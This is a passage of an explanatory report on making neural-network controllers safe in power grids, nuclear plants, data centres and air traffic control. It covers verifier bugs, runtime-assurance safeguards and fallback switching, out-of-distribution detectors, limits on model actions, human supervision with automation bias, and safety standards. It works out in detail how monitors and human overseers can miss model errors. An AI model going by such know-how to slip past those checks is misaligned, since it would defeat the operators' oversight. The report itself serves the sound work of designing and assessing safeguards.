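Verifiers are large programs and can contain bugs. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They can usually catch a false "proof" only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about small transformers, compared with 123 for the overall winner. ACT received full marks on these questions because nobody could show that it was wrong, although it had made ten errors on other problems.

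Sometimes two verification tools contradict each other and both earn points. On 50 cruise-control properties, the winning tool reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two rivals each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one property had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The rules allow both tools to earn points when the counterexample works only within a small tolerance for rounding.

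The organisers eventually want to make every tool write its proofs in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. An operator would then have to trust only the checker.

### Do AI-written proofs change this?

Language models can write proofs about ordinary software, and in *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects them to make formal verification much cheaper. Mistakes in these proofs do little harm because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

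Neural networks benefit less directly from proofs that code is correct. The code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, while the weights determine nearly everything that matters about the network's behaviour. A proof that the routine is correct would hold equally for a carefully trained network and one with random weights.

The proofs could still help with the last two problems. Engineers could use them to establish exactly how the code in a plant rounds and orders its sums, information that Szász and colleagues found missing. AI can also write verifiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote most of Vibecheck over two months, and Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded errors in the main track. If such verifiers also produced checkable proofs, it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI had written the verifiers. A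 grid operator would still have to decide whether 60% to 100% of maximum demand was the right range to verify, and how many megawatts of overload its lines could take.

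## Can safeguards around the model make it safe to use?

An operator can also leave the neural network unverified and instead verify a much simpler safeguard between it and the equipment. Similarly, after major surgery, some hospital patients can press a button to give themselves more morphine. Nobody can verify that a patient in pain will press it sensibly, so the pump has to keep the dose safe however often the patient presses.

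### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. A complex controller normally runs the equipment because it performs best. A monitor checks the equipment's state and switches to a simpler, verified controller when that state gets too close to being unsafe. As Crenshaw (2008) summarised it, the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

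Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast, complicated program is allowed to rearrange a list but not change its items, and a short program checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead, so the final output is always right, whatever the fast program does.

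Commands to equipment are harder to check, because there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex uses an easier test, whether the simple controller could still recover if the equipment obeyed the command. A command that passes may be wasteful, but it isn't dangerous. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older and well-understood 747, can handle.

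Engineers now call this family of designs runtime assurance, and ASTM has published a standard for its use in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the safeguard does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not verify the safeguard again when the controller changes. This helps with vendor updates. A bad update could still make the service worse, but the same safeguard would limit the harm.

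### Setting the switch on a water tank

Suppose a neural network controls the pumps that fill and empty a tank, and the water must stay below 300 cm. If the network makes a mistake, the level can rise by 2 cm a minute. The monitor needs 1 minute to detect the problem, and the fallback pump needs another 4 to stop the rise. The required margin is

rate of rise × (detection time + fallback time) = 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 cm

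The monitor must therefore act at 290 cm or lower. At 295 cm the tank is not yet overflowing, but nothing can stop the water from reaching 305 cm. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which is no longer safe even though it hasn't hit anything. The margin a vehicle needs grows with the square of its speed. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 800 metres from 40.

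The calculation can fail if its assumptions are wrong. If a storm makes the level rise by 3 cm a minute, the water climbs 15 cm after the switch point and exceeds the limit by 5 cm. Engineers can add a buffer, but a large buffer triggers the fallback when nothing is wrong.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the US Air Force dealt with this in a system that stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, saving him. Its designers had asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, and so decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

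The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back to the network. If it did so at 289 cm, control could switch back and forth repeatedly, as with the wind farms in the earlier example, and this could wear out the pumps. A "latched" design keeps the fallback in charge until the system meets a separate condition. For the tank, the condition might be that the water has fallen to 270 cm and an engineer has found out why it rose so high under the network's control.

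### Choosing a fallback

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback does not have to do everything the network does. For example, the spare pump can waste electricity as long as it prevents a flood.

A second copy of the network would be a poor fallback because it would make the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main worry is a fault shared by every copy of the software, and the established defence is a backup with a different design. Some designs for mobile networks, such as the one in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), fall back on the action that has produced the best result so far. This method is simple, but the pump setting that worked best in dry weather could flood a street in a storm.

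A good fallback makes it much easier to show that a system meets a demanding safety target. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the monitor and fallback fail on 1 in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows on 1 in a million demands. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 4.6 million tests without a failure. About 4,600 such tests of each part would be enough to support the two separate figures.

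The weak point of this safeguard is that the monitor and the network may not fail independently. If a faulty level gauge causes a tenth of the network's dangerous commands, and the monitor reads the same gauge, the monitor will miss all of those commands. The tank then overflows on about 1 in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent, so the monitor should have its own gauge.

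### Google's cooling system and its successors

Google has used neural networks to control the cooling of some of its data centres without a person approving each action. A 2016 version only recommended actions, but staff found that carrying them out took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic version that followed. Every five minutes, the networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the actions that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

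The AI discards any action it has low confidence in and checks the rest against limits the staff have set. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions again before acting on them. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system moves smoothly to a neutral state. Staff can turn off AI control at any time, and the data centre then runs on conventional on-site rules. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have, giving up some savings.

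At launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. These are Google's own figures, and a comparison with the past cannot fully separate the AI's effect from other changes.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairer test at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers alternated daily between a similar AI system and the existing controller, and the AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

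They also explain which limits such a system can guarantee. It can always keep a setting within a fixed range, but it can only predict whether a later reading, such as a water temperature, will stay within its limit. To be cautious, they trained several networks and rejected an action if

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions > limit

Suppose the limit is 7.5°C, the networks predict 7.0°C on average with a spread of 0.3, and α is 2. The total is 7.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.6°C, which is over the limit, so the system rejects the action. But if all the networks share an error, they will agree on a wrong prediction and the spread will be small. If no safe action remains, the existing controller takes over, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which also notes that these were two experiments, not a lasting rollout.

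Swissgrid's autopilot also went from giving advice to acting automatically. The damage it can do is limited because it mostly chooses between two reserves. The limit was even clearer in the December 2025 trial by National Grid and Emerald AI, where the AI could reschedule only non-critical jobs, so the data centre's users risked little more than a delay. But the grid would still have been short of power if the data centre had failed to cut its demand.

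### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers use a detector to catch inputs unlike anything in a network's training data, such as an unusual photograph of an insulator. The detector scores how familiar each input looks and rejects those below a threshold. A level gauge that shows when a tank is too full cannot detect such inputs.

The simplest score is the network's own confidence, but this can be high even for unfamiliar inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant tested a better score in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, one network's raw confidence also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones, while the new score accepted 4.3%. They tuned their method on examples of unfamiliar pictures, but an operator can't collect examples of an emergency that nobody has imagined. *GURU* adds that a model's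 estimates of its own uncertainty get worse under distribution shift, when operators most need them.

Rejecting 5% of familiar inputs would also cause many false alarms. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would raise about 14 of them daily. To reduce that to one a week, the detector would have to accept 99.95% of familiar inputs, and it would then let through more unfamiliar ones.

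Another option is to compare a model's predictions with what happens next. The mobile-network design keeps a running average of the prediction error and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold τ. If the error jumps from zero to a steady size *m*, detection takes

ln(1 − τ/m) / ln β steps, rounded up

where β is the weight the average gives to its own previous value. Say the network also forecasts the tank's level each minute, with τ at 5 cm and β at 0.9. The monitor detects a steady error of 20 cm after 3 minutes, 10 cm after 7 and 6 cm after 18. It never detects one below 5 cm. If the tank relied on this detector and the error was 10 cm, the safety margin would have to grow from 10 cm to 2 × (7 + 4) = 22 cm.

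### Limiting what the model can do

Engineers can limit the size and speed of a model's actions without having to detect its errors. Suppose a network controls the output of a wind farm. A few lines of ordinary code keep that output between 80% and 100% of what is available and let it change by at most 2 percentage points a minute. If the network wrongly orders a complete shutdown, output falls to 98% after a minute and stops at 80% after ten, which gives staff time to notice. But the code would also hold back a correct emergency shutdown, so the emergency stop needs a separate path that bypasses both the network and its limits.

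An operator can also prevent the model from acting at all. A data diode lets information travel in only one direction, often by putting a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. The plant can send its readings through the diode to a model on another network, but nothing can come back, so an attacker who takes over the model cannot use that link to reach the pumps.

A diode rules out closed-loop use, which needs a return path. Google's system sent instructions from the cloud to the data centre, so it depended on the local checks. A diode also doesn't stop bad advice from reaching the control system, because a person can read it on a screen and type it in. CISA and its partners warn that AI in operational technology can lead to safety processes being bypassed, which would happen if staff copied recommendations without checking them.

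### Where safeguards run out

The tank is an easy case because engineers know its limit, have a working spare pump and have several minutes to act. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that runtime assurance needs a backup and a switching condition, not just an alarm. The safeguard's designers should also report which states are safe, how much control the safeguard has, its maximum delay and the sensors it relies on. An operator that cannot get these details from a vendor cannot do a calculation like the one for the tank.

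Even the safe set is hard to specify for a whole grid, because it depends on thousands of flows and voltages and changes whenever a line goes out of service. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for calculating safe sets generally do not scale to such complex systems. The alternative is to simulate the fallback's effects as events unfold, but the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

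Controllers that are safe on their own can also cause harm when they run together. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) gives the example of a telecoms network where one controller uses more resources to raise capacity while another withdraws resources to save energy. Some existing remedies reverse the changes only after service has deteriorated, which may be tolerable for a video call but not for a power grid.

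Safeguards that check one command at a time can miss a bad plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies this gap in driving. Suppose a grid battery holds 100 MWh and can supply up to 50 MW. The evening peak will need 40 MW for two hours, or 80 MWh. If the model discharges the battery at 50 MW for an hour in the afternoon, every command is within the limit, but the grid will be 30 MWh short that evening.

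Falling back to a safe state is also a problem for a power grid, which cannot stop the way a car can. Its last resort is to disconnect customers. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, automatic disconnection started during Spain's blackout in April 2025 but did not prevent the collapse. The grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. If an AI system had been in control, a person would have had no time to take over.

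Planning for the next day is easier to protect because operators have hours to check a plan, and they can use Sha's sorting method. A neural network proposes a generator schedule, a conventional simulator checks it, and the operator uses an ordinary schedule if the proposed one fails the check. This catches only the problems that someone has programmed the simulator to check for. A decision about where to build a power line is harder still to protect, since its problems may take years to appear, and by then there is nothing to switch back to.

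Safeguards also add parts that can fail and that attackers can target, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against using them when a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Bounded autonomy in a crisis

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI in critical infrastructure should have "bounded autonomy", with the amount of human control depending on the task. They distinguish four arrangements:

| Person's role | What the AI may do | Suggested use |
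|---|---|---|
| None in routine operation | Act alone within fixed limits, with a fallback | Balancing loads within milliseconds |
| Supervisor | Act unless a person intervenes | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Gatekeeper | Act only after a person approves | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Commander | Work within goals and limits that people set | Large failures, cyberattacks and disaster recovery |

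They would put people in command during a crisis because an AI system that faces a situation outside its training may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They expect such situations to keep arising however good AI becomes. People can reinterpret what is happening, improvise and make moral choices, such as which districts should get power back first.

Sharma and Pursiainen rely on earlier research on crises and AI failures rather than new data, and they do not compare people with AI in the same emergency. They also accept that stress narrows people's attention and makes them misjudge more often. The F-16's automatic system rescued a pilot who could do nothing. Their paper therefore gives good reasons to doubt that AI can handle a crisis alone, but weaker reasons to expect people to do better.

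Two rows of the table also conflict. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave the prevention of cascading failures to automation, because people are too slow, but would put people in command of large failures. A cascading blackout falls under both rows. The work could be divided by time, with simple protective devices that engineers have tested handling the first seconds and people directing the hours of restoration that follow. A model could advise them if it proves useful. This only works if the staff can still run the system by hand after years of leaving the routine work to a machine.

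## Do explanations help control-room staff decide better?

Many operators plan to keep an opaque model safe by having a person supervise it. For this to work, the supervisor has to notice that the model is wrong, know what to do instead, and do it in time. Spotting a bad switching recommendation does not protect the grid if the supervisor cannot work out a better one, or does so only after the line has tripped.

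Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, list the mistakes nuclear staff can make at each stage of an abnormal event. Staff may miss an important alarm among many others, mistake the cause, misjudge how much time is left, or skip a step when they act. Explanations mainly help people find the cause. They don't help someone who has not noticed the alarm, and reading them takes time.

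### Why staff stop checking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) describes a test of it using computerised nuclear procedures. The system puts a green tick beside a step when the plant meets the required condition and a red cross when it does not. Researchers made some of the marks wrong. The participants, who were not licensed to run a reactor, caught the wrong crosses, which interrupt the work and make people investigate, but missed the wrong ticks, which let them carry on.

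In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's rules and their training required. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable, but the checking can add to the shift supervisor's workload.

Staff also have good statistical reasons to stop checking. Suppose 1 grid state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model catches 99% of the dangerous states but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 states:

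| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. If the model checks the grid every five minutes, it will raise about three alarms a day, and staff will see a real one every three or four days. Fifty such models would raise about 158 alarms a day. To make half the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%.

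When the model raises no alarm, it is right 98,901 times out of 98,902. A person who double-checked every such case would make almost 100,000 checks to find one danger. Staff who ignore alarms and trust the model when there is none are responding sensibly to what they see every day, so telling them to be more careful is unlikely to work for long.

An explanation that helped staff dismiss the 999 false alarms quickly would be valuable. But if it also led them to dismiss 10 of the 99 real alarms, the staff and the model together would catch 89% of dangers, compared with 99% for the model alone.

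### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice, yet they still have to take over when something unusual happens.

Medicine provides some of the best measurements of this problem. Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

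The evidence from control rooms is weaker. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, controllers who tried an AI tool thought that relying on it could make them less vigilant and erode their skills over time. Two worried that trainees would copy the tool's strategy before developing their own. These are opinions from people who had used the tool for a couple of hours at most.

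### Experiments with air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have taken part in some of the most detailed experiments on explanations. Their task is to resolve "conflicts", in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports on the EU-funded MAHALO project, which recruited 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and got usable data from 32. Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, each handled 18 more with an AI system that suggested a new heading for one of the aircraft. Some suggestions were based on the controller's own habits, some were based on the group's, and others came from a model that used neither.

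The researchers also varied the amount of explanation. Controllers saw the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, or with the diagram and a sentence giving the reason, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

Westin and colleagues found that more explanation had no significant overall effect on anything they measured, including acceptance, workload and response time. If anything, it made air traffic controllers less willing to accept the advice. The researchers think this is because controllers have their own preferred distance between aircraft, and the fuller display made it easier to see when the advice differed from it. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose habits were close to the advice typically left the distance unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

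An explanation is useful if it helps someone reject unsuitable advice, even though a vendor might see the rejection as a failure. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim for informed decisions rather than agreement. Their experiment measured how controllers responded to the advice, not whether they could catch a dangerous suggestion, so it can't show whether the controllers' changes were improvements.

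*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another MAHALO paper, uses the term "perfect AI" for a system that does the right thing for reasons the controller understands. "The right thing" means what the controller would have done, so a system that copied a controller's mistakes could qualify.

Hurter and colleagues tested 21 people, including experienced controllers and students close to finishing their training. Their tool used a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by trial and error, rather than a neural network. Participants watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds, studied the tool's solution for up to a minute, and then drew their own. The tool's solution was shown in one of three ways: alone, with a heat map of the safe and conflicting paths the algorithm had explored, or as a storyboard with alternatives.

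All the experienced controllers preferred the solution alone, mainly because they could decide faster. Participants overall also said they understood it better than the storyboard. Their trust in the tool did not differ significantly between the displays. In brain recordings, the experts' immediate reaction to the storyboard appeared more favourable, but the difference was not significant.

The students were more open to the tool's advice and more often said that a solution different from their own made them doubt themselves. That could help when the tool is right, but it is dangerous when the tool is wrong.

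Several controllers thought detailed explanations would be more useful in training or planning than during live traffic. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), the developers likewise let instructors replay an AI system's decisions step by step after a session, but considered that much detail an unnecessary burden in routine work.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Controllers thought aloud as they watched AI systems direct simulated traffic on a display that highlighted the aircraft each system treated as relevant. They noticed that one system was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The gap was closing at only 12 knots, which they considered "basically nothing", so they could tell that the system was too cautious. However, they were only observing, with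 no traffic of their own to manage.

### Experiments in grid and nuclear control rooms

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses an AI tool called GridOptions to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. The tool proposes several remedies, and staff can open tables showing how much power each line would carry under each one. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight of the senior staff who use it. Everyone completed the 11 set tasks, four of them without help, and their average trust in AI support was 69 out of 100. Three of the eight also rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and its workload at zero, but the researchers picked two of those three because they had done so well on the tasks.

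The test included no poor advice from the tool and did not compare staff with and without it. It shows that staff can use GridOptions, but not that they would notice a bad option. AI4REALNET, the EU project that funded the work, has designed 12 scenarios for testing AI in grids, railways and air traffic, with simulated cyberattacks and failures, according to the EU's CORDIS research database. Such tests would be much more informative.

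Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that licensed nuclear control-room crews appeared to do better when displays showed what local automation was doing, including controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. These devices follow fixed logic, so a display can show exactly why one acted. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is not guaranteed to show why the network produced its output.

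The results for software that makes more complex decisions are mixed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a prominent US military framework for showing people what an automated system is doing and why. People sometimes performed better with more information, but there was little evidence that they became more aware of the situation.

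### When people and AI do worse together

To find out whether supervision helps, researchers need to measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments that measured all three. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

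The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Two tasks from the same research team, with AI systems of equal accuracy, illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, when people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either did alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the two together did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations.

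This is a problem for operators, who usually buy a neural network for a task it does better than their staff. But the experiments measured overall performance, whereas a supervisor is there mainly for the rare cases when the model is badly wrong. A supervisor who makes routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if she prevents one blackout, and we can't tell from the meta-analysis whether she would.

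Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference on average. The results varied greatly between experiments, so some explanations may have helped and others may have done harm. Many participants were students or online workers. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a similar problem with older research on automation, where only 4 of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis included anyone other than students.

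Other research often measures whether people trust a system instead of whether they decide well. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 papers on explanations. Some found that explanations increased trust and reliance, while others found they added mental effort, slowed people down or left trust unchanged. In interviews for *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), several participants trusted the AI more when it explained its advice, and one said, "I'm not skeptical at all," an attitude that would be worrying in a control-room supervisor.

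*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is right to define a helpful explanation as one that measurably improves how people perform. Acceptance still matters to some extent because, as Zech and colleagues note, building managers turn off systems they do not trust.

### An explanation has to be checkable

The experiments make more sense if explanations help only when checking them is quicker than solving the problem from scratch. If a heat map marks a spot on a photograph, an inspector can look there and see whether the insulator is cracked. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that explanations helped in similar tasks, where factory workers looked for defects and radiologists looked for lung lesions. Experienced controllers, by contrast, could resolve a conflict between two aircraft by themselves, so reading an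 explanation only slowed them down.

Suppose a display shows a shift supervisor that wind contributed 0.4 to a line's risk score and loading contributed 0.2. Both numbers could be correct whether or not the line is in danger, so she can't use them to check whether it is. If the display instead shows that the line will carry 112% of its limit should a certain transformer fail, she can run that case in a simulator. This prediction gives her a reason to act that she can test without trusting the neural network, even though it doesn't explain how the network reached its output.

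People also need to see how the model's advice turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on working with AI has paid too little attention to how people learn. Unlike hurricane forecasters, control-room staff who reroute power after an alarm may never learn whether the line would have failed, so years of experience may not teach them when to overrule the model.

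### Alternatives to explanations

The simplest alternative to an explanation is to show how confident the model is. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for a grid assistant that warns staff in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. This gives staff time to prepare before they have to take over. But the assistant won't warn them if its model is overconfident about an unfamiliar input.

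A more promising approach is to offer several options with their simulated consequences, as GridOptions does. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that evidence for and against each option makes people less likely to rely on the AI too much or too little. That is plausible, because staff have to compare the options instead of pressing "accept", but the TenneT trial did not test this claim. The approach fails if the tool leaves out the best option and nobody thinks to look for it.

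Cho and Lee designed a similar display for nuclear plants. It gives several possible diagnoses with the model's confidence in each, estimates the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically, and warns staff when a sensor may be faulty. They have not reported any tests with control-room staff.

Operators can also have staff practise regularly without the model, on a simulator or during quiet periods. This keeps their skills up and shows how well they would do if the model failed. For decisions that can wait, such as the next day's plan, staff could write down their own answer before they see the model's. *Fostering human learning* notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often gives better results than either alone, but a person's judgement is no longer independent once they have seen the AI's answer.

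Even a human adviser can lose independence. Bye describes Swedish nuclear crews with a technical adviser who was meant to give an independent second opinion. The adviser became another team member, took on tasks from the shift supervisor, and did not improve the crew's general performance. Advisers seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room.

### How much credit does supervision deserve?

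An operator whose safety argument relies on staff supervising the model should measure how often they catch its mistakes. It can plant errors in simulator sessions, including dangers the model fails to flag, and compare what staff decide before and after they see the model's output. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this comparison to detect people who abandon a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice.

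Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on 1 in 1,000 demands, and crews catch 18 of 20 planted errors. From these tests, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that crews miss fewer than about 28% of errors, so dangerous advice gets past them on fewer than roughly 1 in 3,500 demands. The rate would be 1 in 10,000 if crews caught 90% of errors, but 20 tests are too few to establish that. Even if the crews had caught all 20, the operator could claim no better than about 1 in 7,200.

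These figures also hold only if crews are as alert on an ordinary night shift as they are in the simulator. Crews who know that someone has planted errors will look for them, so the operator should plant only a few among many normal cases.

The credit should also depend on the task. For next-day plans, which staff have time to check, the operator can reasonably claim the rate it measured. It should claim less if staff see only the readings that the model used, because a faulty sensor would give both wrong data. If the process can collapse in half a minute, as Spain's grid did, the operator should claim no credit for human intervention and rely on automatic protection.

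## What evidence do infrastructure safety regulators accept?

Safety regulators judge equipment largely by how its makers designed, built and tested it. They wrote most of their rules for machines whose designers knew what every part was for, and neural networks fit those rules badly. Aviation has gone furthest in writing new rules. Nuclear regulators mostly apply their existing principles to the whole system around a model, while electricity regulators have so far asked for little evidence about the models themselves.

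### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, such as one that stops a pump before a tank overflows. Process plants and carmakers have their own standards based on it. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how rarely they may fail dangerously:

| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Functions needed more often or continuously: failures per hour |
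|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and the operator will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail on at most 1 in 500 demands, which calls for SIL 2.

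For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a design meets such a figure, because they know roughly how often relays and sensors break. Software fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it, not because it wears out, and every copy contains the same mistake. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on working methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. One is traceability, which means that each safety requirement should lead to part of the design, then to code and a test, so that an assessor can follow the chain in both directions.

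In a conventional controller, the assessor can find the line of code that stops the pump at 290 cm. If a neural network has learned to do the same job, no single weight represents 290 cm, so the assessor can't trace the requirement to the code.

The standard also recommends tests that exercise every branch of a program, but neural networks can pass these too easily. The toy network needs only two tests. A loading of 0.9 with a wind share of 0.6 puts both hidden units above zero, and a loading of 0.1 with a wind share of 0.2 puts both at zero. Together, these tests run every branch both ways, but they cover only two of the four combinations of unit states and do not show whether the alarm sounds at the right time.

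The 2010 edition mentions AI in a table of software techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against using AI to correct faults at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The entry covers only fault correction, and a developer may still use a technique that is not recommended if the assessor accepts the reasons. People sometimes describe the entry as a ban on neural networks, which overstates it.

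### What the AI supplements add

ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but other known methods can supply the missing evidence. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A short decision tree might belong in Class I, while a large neural network could be in Class II or III, depending on the task and the evidence available.

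The report also considers where the AI sits:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that decides when to stop the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for faults in the shutdown's sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that writes or checks the shutdown's code |
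| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A network that runs the pump, with a separate shutdown |
| D | Kept apart so that it cannot affect safety | A network that analyses data exported from the plant |

Level C is easy to underestimate because AI outside the safety system can still force the operator to buy a better safety system. Suppose the network that runs the pump makes mistakes, so the tank needs its shutdown once a year instead of once every 10 years. To keep overflows down to one in 5,000 years, the shutdown may then fail on only 1 in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

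ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can describe good practice but cannot set requirements. ISO and IEC designed its successor, TS 22440, to set requirements in one part and give guidance and examples in two others. An operator using either document still has to persuade an assessor that the evidence supports the claimed safety integrity level (SIL).

### How much authority an aviation AI may have

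The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. It had planned a binding regulation called "Part AI", but its *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) record that it cancelled this in favour of detailed specifications, a form of soft law. EASA wanted a link to the EU AI Act that would leave room for aviation's existing approval processes.

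EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. It presented four levels to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026), and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes their subdivisions. The last column gives rough equivalents from the electricity sector.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Equivalent on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting archived sensor readings |
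| 1A and 1B | Provides information (1A) or helps people decide (1B) | Hydro-Québec's forecasts; CAISO's outage reviews |
| 2A and 2B | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) | Swissgrid's autopilot, whose results staff check |
| 3A and 3B | Acts with little or no human involvement; people can override 3A but not 3B | A network that disconnects customers within a fraction of a second |

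The 2025 proposal covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that explores level 3, including operations with nobody present.

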